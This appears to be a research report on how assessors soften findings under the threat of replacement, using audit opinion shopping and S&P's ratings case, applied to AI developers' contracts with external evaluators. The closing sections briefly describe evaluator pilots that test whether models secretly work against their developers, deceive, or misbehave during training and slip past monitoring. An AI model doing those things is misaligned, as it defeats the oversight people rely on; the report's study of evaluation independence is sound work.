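Companies made the suspect dismissals an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. Lennox suggests that a company may wait until it is fairly sure of a bad opinion, may want to leave the new auditor less time to find problems, or may need longer to find a compliant firm. A genuine dispute about the accounts would also tend to come up late, so timing is only supporting evidence.

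Most of the companies had an audit committee, a group of directors whose job includes overseeing the auditor. These committees approved 38% of the dismissals that looked like opinion shopping and 65% of the others. The filings don't show whether a missing approval meant that the committee objected or that nobody consulted it, so Lennox looked at how often the committees met. Committees that took part in a dismissal usually met more often that year, and they met no less often when the dismissal looked like opinion shopping. He concluded that the committees had mostly objected.

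Audit committees that Lennox's model identified as likely to have objected to a dismissal lost more of their independent members that year, but not significantly more of the members with ties to the company. The independent members may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them. Lennox found no similar pattern among directors outside the audit committee, and the result held when he controlled for financial health, which suggests that financial trouble doesn't explain the departures. His data cover only dismissals that went ahead, so they leave out any committee that successfully protected an auditor.

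The board committees in the White House accord resemble these audit committees but apparently have no vote on dismissing the external auditor, so they would have even less chance of stopping a developer's managers from replacing it. Departures from the committees might still be informative, especially if several members left soon after a change of auditor.

### Adverse opinions on internal controls

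Sarbanes-Oxley made independent audit committees responsible for hiring auditors, which might have ended opinion shopping, but it also introduced auditor opinions on internal controls, which companies could shop for too. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) studied adverse opinions of this kind in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. These opinions are the closest equivalent in accounting to what an AI developer's external auditor might say about its safety controls.

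An auditor who finds a flaw in a company's controls has to decide how serious it is. If there is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get past the controls, the flaw is a "material weakness", and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion unless the company has fixed it by year-end. A less serious flaw is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor must report to the managers and the audit committee but which doesn't require an adverse opinion. Honest auditors can disagree about which category a flaw belongs in, and a company can exploit that by looking for an auditor who would call its flaw a significant deficiency.

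Regulators already suspected that auditors were reporting too few weaknesses. The data company Audit Analytics counted 629 material weaknesses in the first year after the act and 141 in 2011. Some of the fall was real improvement, but the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, said that audit firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions on controls in 15% of the audits its inspectors had examined over three years.

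Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to US data from 2005 to 2011, covering 11,361 company-years (one company in one year) according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. They calculated each company's chance of an adverse opinion on controls with and without a new auditor, and found that companies tended to make the choice with the lower chance. The result was statistically significant at the 5% level, according to the American Accounting Association. The equivalent measure for going-concern opinions was not significant in the same model. They concluded that companies had more reason to manage opinions on controls because investors find these harder to predict. Investors can often see that a company is running out of money, but they can't inspect its controls. Similarly, outsiders can test a released AI model but can't see whether the developer's internal monitoring works.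 By this reasoning, a developer would gain more from a lenient opinion on its controls than from a lenient test of its model.

Competition between auditors seemed to help companies shop for opinions. Newton and colleagues found that successful shopping occurred mainly in metropolitan areas with more competition, which they measured by market concentration and by how close the auditor's nearest rival was in market share. It was also more common when companies dismissed their auditors in the second half of the financial year. The link with competition fits the prediction by Bolton and colleagues that a second rating agency can make matters worse if the issuer picks which opinion to publish. But the evidence is only a correlation, and cities with many competing auditors differ in other ways. A single dominant AI evaluator wouldn't necessarily be better, because a developer with no alternative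 might go without an evaluator.

Newton and colleagues cite a contrasting study by Ettredge and colleagues, which found that companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors and to choose better ones. These companies may want to show investors that they take the problem seriously. Both findings can be true, since some companies could look for worse auditors even if companies on average tend to hire better ones.

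Companies also seem to shop for opinions on their controls more often when investors are optimistic, according to the American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*. If AI developers behave similarly, outsiders should watch changes of auditor most closely during a boom, when investors are probably least inclined to ask about them.

### Going-concern warnings and what came afterwards

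Lennox's method shows whether companies move towards more favorable opinions, but not whether those opinions are wrong. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, distinguished two motives for switching. A company may switch "for a different view" because it thinks its auditor is too strict, or "for impaired independence" because it wants an auditor who gives in to pressure, and only the second motive should lead to worse audits.

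Choi and colleagues studied 30,333 company-years in the US after Sarbanes-Oxley, including 2,524 changes of auditor, and used Lennox's method to identify the switches that looked like shopping. Companies that made those switches later had to correct their accounts more often, and their reported profits depended more on accounting estimates that managers can adjust. They also paid higher fees to the new auditors. The researchers concluded that companies were mostly looking for less independent auditors. The fees are the weakest evidence for this, because a troubled company is riskier to audit and a strict auditor would also charge it more. The corrections are stronger evidence. Troubled companies might also make more mistakes, but the researchers tried to match companies in similar condition.

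The same four researchers later published a larger analysis in an accounting journal. It covered 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies with losses or negative cash flow, according to *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (American Accounting Association, 2019). An estimated 57% of the companies engaged in opinion shopping. Auditors gave going-concern warnings to 16% of the shoppers and 28% of the others. Among the companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others.

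The researchers counted a company as a shopper if it made whichever choice, keeping or switching its auditor, had the lower predicted chance of a warning. A company that kept its auditor out of habit would count as a shopper if staying happened to carry the lower chance. The 57% therefore can't be read as the share of companies that deliberately tried to influence the opinion.

A related problem is that some of the gap in warnings would exist even if no company had shopped. The researchers' example of shopping is a company that leaves an auditor who gave it a warning last year. A similar company that kept its auditor would count as a non-shopper and would be likely to get another warning, because auditors tend to repeat their opinions. Such companies raise the share of warnings among non-shoppers, both overall and among those that went bankrupt.

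The analysis of errors in the accounts is more convincing. Companies that shopped by switching had significantly more misstatements than non-shoppers, while those that shopped by staying did not. The researchers' explanation is that a new auditor spends a lot in its first years learning about a client and needs to keep the client long enough to recover the cost, whereas an established auditor has already recovered much of it and can better resist pressure. The audit firms that took on the most switching shoppers also tended to do poorer work for their other clients, and were often outside the four largest firms. An AI developer's newly hired auditor will be most vulnerable to pressure when it writes its first report on the developer's controls.

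The researchers found that opinion shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, soon after the new audit regulator began work, but later returned to its earlier level. This conflicts with Newton and colleagues' result for going-concern opinions. One of the two samples covers only troubled companies, and Newton and colleagues tested the two kinds of shopping against each other in one model. The conflict is a reason not to put much weight on any single estimate.

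### Replacing the person and keeping the firm

A company can also get a different opinion by having its audit firm replace the person doing the audit. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, pressed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, to take Carl Bass off its account because he had questioned some of its accounting, and Andersen removed him. A count of audit firm changes would have missed this.

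China is a good place to study such cases because the engagement partner, who leads the audit, has to sign the report. In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) applied Lennox's method to the choice of partner rather than audit firm, using 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012. They found that clients did shop successfully for opinions. Success was more likely when the client was economically important to the audit firm, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Successful shoppers later reported lower-quality earnings.

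They also compared the two partners' records. Where a company's opinion improved after the change, the new partner was generally more inclined to give clean opinions than the old one. This check matters because it doesn't rely on a predicted opinion. Chinese companies also seem to switch partners to get better opinions on their internal controls. *Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* links the practice to lower earnings quality and to more "tunneling", in which controlling shareholders move a company's money or assets to themselves.

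The result didn't hold in Spain, where *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies successfully shopped for opinions by switching audit firms but not by switching partners. Chen and colleagues had chosen to study China partly because investors there had weak legal protection, auditors competed fiercely and faced little risk of lawsuits, and audit firms had weak internal quality control. A client has less to gain from asking for a different partner when the audit firm checks its partners' work closely.

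An AI developer that hired a large accounting or consulting firm as its external auditor could similarly ask for a more agreeable partner, while the firm's name stayed the same in every public document. This would be harder with a small nonprofit evaluator, which may have only one team able to do the work.

The strongest evidence that opinion shopping can be innocent comes from companies that move between offices of the same US audit firm. Chen, Francis and Hou (2019), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that companies did improve their going-concern opinions this way. But the successful ones were mostly at low risk of bankruptcy, tended to choose offices that rarely gave warnings to companies that went on to survive, and had better earnings quality afterwards than the unsuccessful ones. Another version of the paper, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion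 Shopping and Earnings Quality*, covers 2000 to 2015 and reports stronger effects for moves to larger offices and offices that specialized in the client's industry. The successful companies seem to have wanted a more accurate opinion, which for a healthy company is also a more favorable one.

Lennox's test would come out positive whether a company escaped an honest auditor or a mistaken one, so researchers have to look at what happened later. For financial accounts, this means corrections, bankruptcies and the quality of earnings. AI has fewer such outcomes, and a developer that replaced an evaluator could say that the old one raised false alarms, and it could be years before anyone was able to check.

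### What the method misses

The predicted opinions come from a model that uses only a few public facts about each company, while managers and auditors know much more. Suppose a company with a going-concern warning secures new funding, which last year's accounts don't show. The funding makes it more attractive to a new auditor and also earns it a clean opinion. In the model, the clean opinion would look like evidence that new auditors are lenient, and the switch like evidence that the company exploited this. Purely random prediction errors would tend to hide real shopping, but errors of this kind could create the appearance of it.

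Companies also leave auditors for reasons that researchers can't observe. In Lennox's US sample, only 163 of the 828 companies gave a reason for dismissing their auditor, most commonly to pay lower fees. When he left out those 163, the estimate of θ₁ barely changed, falling from 1.77 to 1.67. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out other motives among the 665 that gave no reason. His second equation also leaves out last year's opinion as a separate influence, so any other reason for companies with bad opinions to leave, such as a quarrel over how the auditor behaved, would look like a search for a better opinion.

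The method also needs a lot of data. If five AI developers each had four evaluators, all up for renewal once a year, the 4.3% rate of auditor dismissals would produce less than one dismissal a year. That is too few to estimate how much a lenient replacement attracts a developer. An observer would instead have to ask directly what the old evaluator would have reported about the new model.

Lennox excluded auditor resignations from his sample because he wanted to study the companies' choices. He also excluded departures that both sides had agreed on or described differently. This was sensible, but it may leave out some of the worst cases, where an auditor quits because the client won't accept criticism. A company can also ask its auditor to resign and then report a resignation, although Lennox thought few did, because earlier research had found clear differences between companies that reported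 resignations and those that reported dismissals. Studies of completed switches also miss catering, because the auditor stays in place. An AI evaluator that turns down a new contract because the developer has cut its access would be counted as a resignation in a study like Lennox's, if it was counted at all.

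## How the threat of replacement can soften a report

The threat of replacement can soften an assessor's report even if the client never replaces that assessor, since a client has no reason to drop one that caters to it. The client doesn't have to state the threat, because the assessor may have noticed which of its rivals the client stopped hiring, and after which reports.

### What an assessor has to lose

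*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) and a companion paper explain where an auditor's quasi-rent comes from. The first audit of a new client costs the most because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Firms competing for the client will bid less than that first audit costs them, expecting to recover the loss later, when the work is cheaper for them but a rival would still have to start from scratch.

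Suppose the first audit costs $3 million and each later one costs $2 million. An auditor that expects to stay five years could win the client with a flat fee of $2.2 million a year. It loses $0.8 million in the first year and earns $0.2 million in each of the next four, which just covers the loss. If the client leaves after a year, the auditor never recovers the $0.8 million, so the client can use the threat of leaving as leverage.

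The auditor's other clients have the opposite effect. If people discover that it favored one client, it may lose the rest, so the quasi-rents from all of them act as a "collateral bond" for honest work. A large firm has a larger bond and should therefore be harder to pressure. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much as they learn about a client, and that DeAngelo had paid too little attention to what clients want from an audit. The second objection matters more here, because the bond only works if the other clients want an assessor that outsiders believe. Clients that would welcome some leniency have no reason to leave.

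A client can be worth more to an assessor than the fees for the assessment. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that rating agencies also earn money from other services, which remains a source of conflict.

### When an assessor gives way

An assessor that cares only about its own losses will soften a report if

Δp × V > q × C

Δp is how much a candid report raises the chance of dismissal, and V is what the relationship is worth to the assessor. On the other side, q is the chance that someone exposes the softened report, and C is what exposure would cost the assessor in lost clients, lawsuits and penalties.

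In a hypothetical case, an assessor's relationship with a developer is worth $4 million, and a candid report raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points. A softened report has a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the assessor $10 million. The expected cost of candor is 0.30 × $4 million = $1.2 million, and the expected cost of softening is 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million, so the assessor softens the report. With the other numbers unchanged, candor would cost less if the chance of exposure were above 12%, if exposure cost more than $24 million, or if the relationship were worth less than about $1.7 million.

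Δp is the added chance of dismissal due to criticism, which can be much smaller than the total chance. If the client would replace the assessor 30% of the time anyway and 35% of the time after criticism, candor has an expected cost of only 0.05 × $4 million = $0.2 million. An assessor that expects to lose the client whatever it writes has little reason to soften its report.

Real assessors also care about doing honest work, which gives them another reason not to soften a report. But softening rarely requires an outright lie. An auditor can call a flaw a "significant deficiency" when it leans towards "material weakness", and an evaluator can add a cautious sentence about the limits of its tests. These small changes are hard to expose because an honest colleague might have written the same thing. Pressure probably has the most effect on close judgments and little effect on findings that anyone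 could check.

### When the client's threat is credible

Dismissal also has to be worthwhile for the client, or the assessor can ignore the threat. The condition is

G > S + D

where G is the gain the client expects from a kinder report, S is the cost of switching and D is the damage from the suspicion that a switch arouses. Suppose a kinder report would be worth $6 million to the client and a new assessor has a 50% chance of providing one, so that G is $3 million. If switching and suspicion cost $1 million each, the threat is credible. If the switch is public and the suspicion costs $2.5 million, the client would lose by carrying out its threat. An assessor that realizes this will put Δp close to zero and write what it thinks.

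Teoh's 1992 article on dismissal threats also covers the stock market's reaction to auditor switches, which is a large part of D for a listed company. Ha notes in *The information content of auditor switches* that people have traditionally seen a switch as a sign of opinion shopping. Earlier researchers had found that share prices fell on such news. But Ha argues that some switches are good news, for instance if they signal that managers are confident about the company's future. A client with a plausible explanation for switching can therefore reduce D.

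S depends on how easily one assessor can do another's job. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimated what public companies would lose if one of the four largest audit firms closed or if regulators forced companies to change firms. They treated the four firms' services as different products, which implies that a company loses something when it leaves the firm it prefers.

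The condition may understate how credible a threat is when the client has several assessors. A client that dismisses one at a loss of $0.5 million could still gain overall if the others respond by writing softer reports for years. A single public dismissal could then affect many reports, including those of assessors the client never threatens.

### Why few switches can mean two different things

A strong threat of replacement can lead to as few dismissals as a weak one. The figures below are invented and cover 100 cases in which an honest assessor would report something unwelcome.

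| Threat | Candid reports | Share of candid assessors dismissed | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Strong | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Dismissals are most common when the threat of replacement is moderate, because many assessors still risk an unfavorable report. When the threat is strong, only the few assessors who misjudge it or decide to be honest regardless lose the client. The number of dismissals alone therefore doesn't show whether a client is tolerant or intimidating.

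The number of candid reports differs greatly (100 against 10), but this helps an observer only if they know how many problems there were to report. The share of candid assessors who are dismissed is more useful because it compares dismissals with published criticism. But an estimate from ten critical reports would be very rough, and an AI developer may receive fewer than ten in several years.

### Standard & Poor's and the commercial mortgage market

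The best-documented case involves S&P and bonds backed by loans on commercial property such as offices, shops and hotels. The main type of deal, called a fusion deal, combines a few large loans with many smaller ones. Losses fall first on the lowest-ranked bonds, which protects the bonds above them. The AAA bonds' cushion is the share of the pool that has to be lost before they lose anything.

A smaller cushion lets the bank sell more of the deal as AAA bonds, which are worth more. In a $1.5 billion deal, an agency that accepts a cushion of 14.5% allows about $80 million more in AAA bonds than one that requires 20%. Banks shopped around for small cushions and typically hired two agencies, usually those that asked for the least. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares this to an auction in which each agency's bid is its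 standard for a AAA rating. An agency therefore has to weigh asking for the cushion it thinks is right against its chance of being hired.

S&P had dominated this market before the financial crisis but had a much smaller share when new deals resumed in 2010. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) sets out allegations by enforcement staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against Barbara Duka, who ran S&P's ratings of new commercial mortgage deals. According to the staff, she wrote in October 2010 that S&P had lost a deal because "our feedback was much more conservative than the other rating agencies". They alleged that in December her group changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its loan payments.

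Under its published method, S&P assumed high loan payments, such as 8.25% of the loan each year for an office building. It began using the average of the assumed and actual payments whenever the actual payment was lower. For a $100 million office loan with $9 million of annual income and actual payments of 6.25%, income is 1.09 times the payments under the published method (9 ÷ 8.25). Under the new method it is 1.24 times the payments (9 ÷ 7.25), so the loan looks safer.

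S&P's reports to investors kept showing the ratios from the stricter method. According to the staff, S&P won a surge of work in early 2011 and earned about $7 million from six deals it rated this way. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2018), which ended the case against Duka, found that the resulting cushions on seven of eight deals were 25% to 55% below what the disclosed method would have required.

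This may not have been catering. After a nine-day hearing, the judge in the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017) concluded that Duka had changed the method but "there is no evidence she did so for a commercial purpose". He found that she believed the change was analytically justified, and fined her $7,500 for negligently failing to ensure that S&P disclosed it. A Supreme Court decision in another case then entitled her to a new hearing, but she settled in December 2018 for the same amount, without admitting or denying the findings. The dispute shows how hard it is to prove catering, even with access to internal emails. Someone whose strict method keeps losing business has a reason to reconsider it, and may sincerely conclude that it was too strict.

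In July 2011, investors asked why S&P had given a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with a cushion of only 14.5% in a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal, when its published method would have required about 20%. S&P's senior managers investigated, found that the method had been changed and, on 28 July, withdrew the preliminary ratings on that deal and one other. The Goldman Sachs deal could not close on schedule, which angered the banks and the investors.

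The banks then stopped hiring S&P for fusion deals. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, found that it rated none for more than a year, although it kept rating other commercial mortgage bonds. S&P lost this business because it had damaged its reputation by retracting lenient ratings in the middle of a sale. The banks were not simply punishing it for a strict opinion, but it still had to win them back.

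S&P published new criteria in September 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) against S&P, these aimed for a AAA cushion of about 20% on a typical deal, up from 19% under the old criteria, so they looked slightly stricter. S&P supported the figure with an article claiming that losses in conditions like the Great Depression would average about 20%.

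The employee who did the research had first calculated losses above 50% and later about 29.5%. In his notes he wrote that 20% "may be understating the potential losses". After discussions with the group that rated the deals, he left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve. Many of these had the worst losses, and without them his results supported 20%. He told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch". In a later self-evaluation, he wrote of balancing "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution". S&P's own tests on eight comparable deals gave cushions averaging 18.8%, and as low as 14.8%. S&P settled without admitting or denying these findings.

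S&P's first new fusion deal, for JP Morgan, closed in October 2012. JP Morgan also hired three other agencies, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about S&P. By June 2014, banks had hired S&P for about 25 deals under the new criteria.

### Did S&P's ratings become more generous?

Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same bonds in 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014, so differences in bond quality don't affect the comparison. From January 2008 to July 2011, S&P never disagreed with the other two on a fusion bond. After that, its ratings were about a tenth of a notch higher on average, or about a fifth of a notch higher excluding bonds that every agency rated AAA.

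Other results also fit catering. The gap was 0.14 notches for banks that issued a lot of these bonds and an insignificant 0.03 for the others. It was larger on large deals, which probably paid higher fees. Baghai and Becker found no significant change in S&P's ratings relative to the other agencies' ratings on other types of commercial mortgage bonds, where S&P had not lost its business.

During the lockout, S&P's share of fusion deals was about 70 percentage points lower relative to its two rivals and to the earlier period. After the new criteria, the shortfall narrowed to 43 points, a recovery of about 28 points. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), the published version of the paper, also reports that S&P eased its standards compared with other agencies and partly recovered its business.

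The researchers thought it plausible that the higher ratings brought the business back, but this was hard to confirm because S&P might also have cut its prices. They couldn't tell from later losses whether S&P had been too generous or its rivals too strict, because no deal from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted by the time of the 2016 draft. Shopping could also explain part of the gap, if banks hired S&P only for deals it rated more generously than its rivals did.

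In January 2015, the SEC announced that S&P would pay it more than $58 million, plus $12 million to New York and $7 million to Massachusetts, and would stop rating fusion deals for a year (SEC, 2015). The payments covered three SEC cases, including one about home loans. NYU's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services*, an entry in a database of SEC enforcement actions, lists $42 million for the undisclosed change of method in 2011, about six times the fees from the six deals.

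The penalty for the misleading 2012 research and criteria was only $15 million. If the 25 or so later deals paid the same average fee as the earlier six, S&P earned about $29 million from them, before expenses and without counting legal costs or lost reputation. The penalty alone may therefore have been too small to make softening not worthwhile, even if S&P had been certain that the SEC would catch it. The suspension probably added little. In *The SEC banned who from rating what?*, the trade publication GlobalCapital predicted that the suspension would have little effect on banks and investors, who had already adapted to working without S&P.

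### Competition and catering

Researchers have also looked for S&P's behavior across whole markets. A 2013 study of pooled-debt investments by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that catering fitted the evidence better than shopping. Agencies adjusted ratings upwards from what their own models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Knowing that the client had a more lenient alternative was enough to cause this, even if neither agency had lost a deal.

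Becker and Milbourn's 2011 study of Fitch's growth is consistent with this, since it found that ratings from the established agencies, Moody's and S&P, became more generous and less informative. New agencies can also be generous. Flynn and Ghent (2018) found that agencies entering the market for complex securities after the financial crisis gave higher ratings than the established ones. An agency with no track record needs clients and has little reputation to lose, so C is small.

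Competition doesn't always lower standards. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), whom Baghai and Becker cite, found that ratings of insurance companies improved when a new agency challenged a monopoly. Baghai and Becker suggest that the difference may depend on who uses the ratings or on whether a market starts with one agency or two. In theory, competition can weaken an assessor's incentive to protect its reputation by reducing the future profits a good reputation would bring, but it can also strengthen that incentive by giving clients somewhere else to go if the reputation is ruined.

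The evidence on auditors is also mixed. Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which reduced competition between auditors more in some US cities than in others. They found that more competition raised the price of bank loans to auditors' clients, especially clients that mattered a lot to their auditor. Lenders apparently trusted those accounts less, though loan prices are only an indirect measure of audit quality. Ho (2019) found that audit quality was highest at an intermediate level of competition. A monopolist has little reason to make an effort, while intense competition reduces profits and pushes auditors to look for other revenue.

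### Reputation and lawsuits

The strongest evidence against a general softening comes from *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), which studied local offices of the five largest audit firms because a client can matter much more to one office than to the whole firm. No client accounted for more than 0.2% of a firm's business, measured by the sales of the companies it audited, but the average client accounted for about 8% of its office's. If fear of losing a client generally softened reports, offices should have been gentlest with their largest clients, and the study found they were not.

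Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were stricter, not more lenient, with clients that were large relative to the office auditing them. Among 2,439 US companies that had losses or negative cash flow in the 1996 financial year, these relatively large clients were more likely to receive going-concern warnings. In a broader sample, auditors also gave them less freedom to adjust profits through accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis concluded that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed fear of losing fees. They calculated that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five largest audit firms. They also cite Wilson and Grimlund (1990), who found that offices whose audits the SEC had judged deficient had more trouble keeping and attracting clients.

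In the assessor's condition, a large client raises V, but it raises q and C even more, because more people are watching and the losses are bigger. The study shows the net effect of client size in one legal environment. It assumes that auditors treat small clients objectively, so it wouldn't detect softening that affected all clients equally. Francis sent the study to the SEC as evidence that dependence on fees doesn't make auditors lenient, while the agency was considering whether to ban auditors from consulting for the companies they audit. His professorship was named after KPMG, one of the five firms. A few years later Arthur Andersen, another of the five, took Carl Bass off the Enron account and then collapsed, so even a C large enough to destroy the firm doesn't always prevent softening.

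Rating agencies also risk their reputations. The judge in Duka's case explained that if an agency keeps loosening its standards, investors will eventually stop trusting it and issuers will then take their business elsewhere. S&P's lockout shows that this can happen quickly. It also shows a weakness in the judge's argument, because once S&P's reputation was damaged, it had less to protect and more reason to chase business.

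### Where the threat is strongest

The threat of replacement is strongest when a client has many assessors to choose from, because a candid report then adds more to the chance of dismissal. Fusion deals usually needed two ratings, at least one from S&P, Moody's or Fitch, and the SEC judge noted evidence that a bank with one of those didn't care who provided the second. The number of officially recognized rating agencies grew from three in 2003 to ten by 2017.

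Easy switching has a similar effect. Each bond deal is a new contract and the bank already has several preliminary opinions, so S is close to zero. By contrast, a company that changes auditors has to explain its business to a new firm.

A client that can dismiss an assessor privately avoids most of the consequences of switching. A bank that rejected S&P as a rater before announcing a deal did not have to explain the decision to investors. US companies, by contrast, have to report a change of auditor, which gives investors a chance to ask why.

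A weak reaction from readers helps the client because a switch then raises less suspicion and the assessor loses less if someone exposes a softened report. Readers can react strongly only if they have something to compare the report with. Investors questioned the 14.5% cushion in 2011 partly because S&P had published criteria that pointed to a larger one, and they had about a week to decide whether to buy.

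## What AI developers can do to an evaluator under current contracts

A listed US company that dismisses its auditor must hire another, because it still needs audited accounts, and must report the change publicly. AI evaluators mostly work under private contracts, and a developer that stops using an evaluator may not need to replace it. Depending on the contract, the developer can also keep the evaluator but refuse permission to publish, delete passages from a report, reject individual staff or grant less access than the evaluator asked for.

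### Approval and secrecy in OpenAI's standard terms

The most detailed public terms are the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), taken from agreements with organizations that assess its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

The publication clause lets evaluators use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and discloses nothing confidential. They must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. The clause lists no grounds on which OpenAI may or may not refuse. Output from any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date is also confidential, including whatever the evaluator created or discovered with the model. Results therefore become easier to publish once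 OpenAI releases the model, but they stay confidential if OpenAI cancels the release or uses the model only internally.

The confidentiality clause is broader. It covers the work product, the terms of the agreement, and anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology while doing the work. The evaluator may use this information only to do its job for OpenAI.

OpenAI also published some exceptions. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work on publicly released models without approval. But these exceptions refer to a "Researcher", whereas the other two clauses refer to a "Supplier", so they seem to come from a different kind of agreement. An evaluator that signed the supplier version may not be covered by them.

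Suppose an evaluator under the supplier terms reports that a model can help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers, and OpenAI doesn't invite it to test the next model. The evaluator could probably say that it had not tested the new model, since that is a fact about its own work. But it would need OpenAI's permission to explain why, because the finding is part of its work product and anything OpenAI told it about the decision is arguably information about OpenAI's business.

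The evaluator could still test the new model after release, as any customer can, and publish what it found. But it would probably have lost access to the versions that OpenAI gives some evaluators, such as models with fewer safeguards. If the released model refused to help with the hospital attack, the evaluator couldn't easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or its safeguards had prevented it from helping. That matters because attackers sometimes get around safeguards.

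A court could order the evaluator to disclose its findings. Under the exceptions OpenAI published, the evaluator would have to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If its contract limits confidentiality to two years, the evaluator could also wait, but by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times.

OpenAI says that it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. It also says it asked outside assessors to check its method for estimating how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Few companies disclose that much about advice they reject. Still, the approved reports don't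 show how many others OpenAI refused to approve or how much an evaluator changed to get approval.

A developer can also affect when a report comes out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which is that OpenAI should have time to fix the problems they find before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But if the waiting period runs past the model's release, customers may adopt the model before they can read the criticism. Bond issuers gained a similar advantage by delaying their less favorable ratings until after the sale. A fixed limit on the delay would reduce this risk, as would publishing a one-line warning at release and the details later.

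### Why refusing payment leaves access as the main lever

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. It says, "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment." This improves on the way issuers paid rating agencies before 2008.

The promise to pay regardless of findings covers only the current assessment. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $400,000 for testing each of OpenAI's next four models. If it writes a harsh report on the first, OpenAI still pays the full $400,000. OpenAI could then hire someone else for the other three without breaking its promise, and the evaluator would lose the $1.2 million it expected from them.

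An evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, has no such income to lose. Transluce is doing its current work at OpenAI without pay, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. A developer can instead withdraw access from evaluators like these.

Access is valuable because only the developer can grant it. A consultancy that loses a client can look for another that pays as well, but an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models and training records cannot get it elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters for safety. Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. By then a badly behaved model may already have caused harm inside the company, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much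 as on the model. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught it.

Access also lets a nonprofit do research that others can't, which helps it recruit staff and persuade donors. Its leaders may sincerely believe that access on poor terms does more good than no access. That belief can lead them to accept a bad compromise that someone working for a fee would refuse.

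Refusing payment still helps an evaluator, because a nonprofit that takes no money from developers can lose access to one of them and still have other work and the means to pay its staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits the group to continuing its fully public research and incident investigations alongside the pilot. An evaluator that works with several developers also depends less on each of them, though access to one company's internal records can't replace access to another's.

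### OpenAI's embedded pilots

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI described the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

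Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI picked the run and agreed to METR's access, and METR decides what to look for within those limits. There is a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well.

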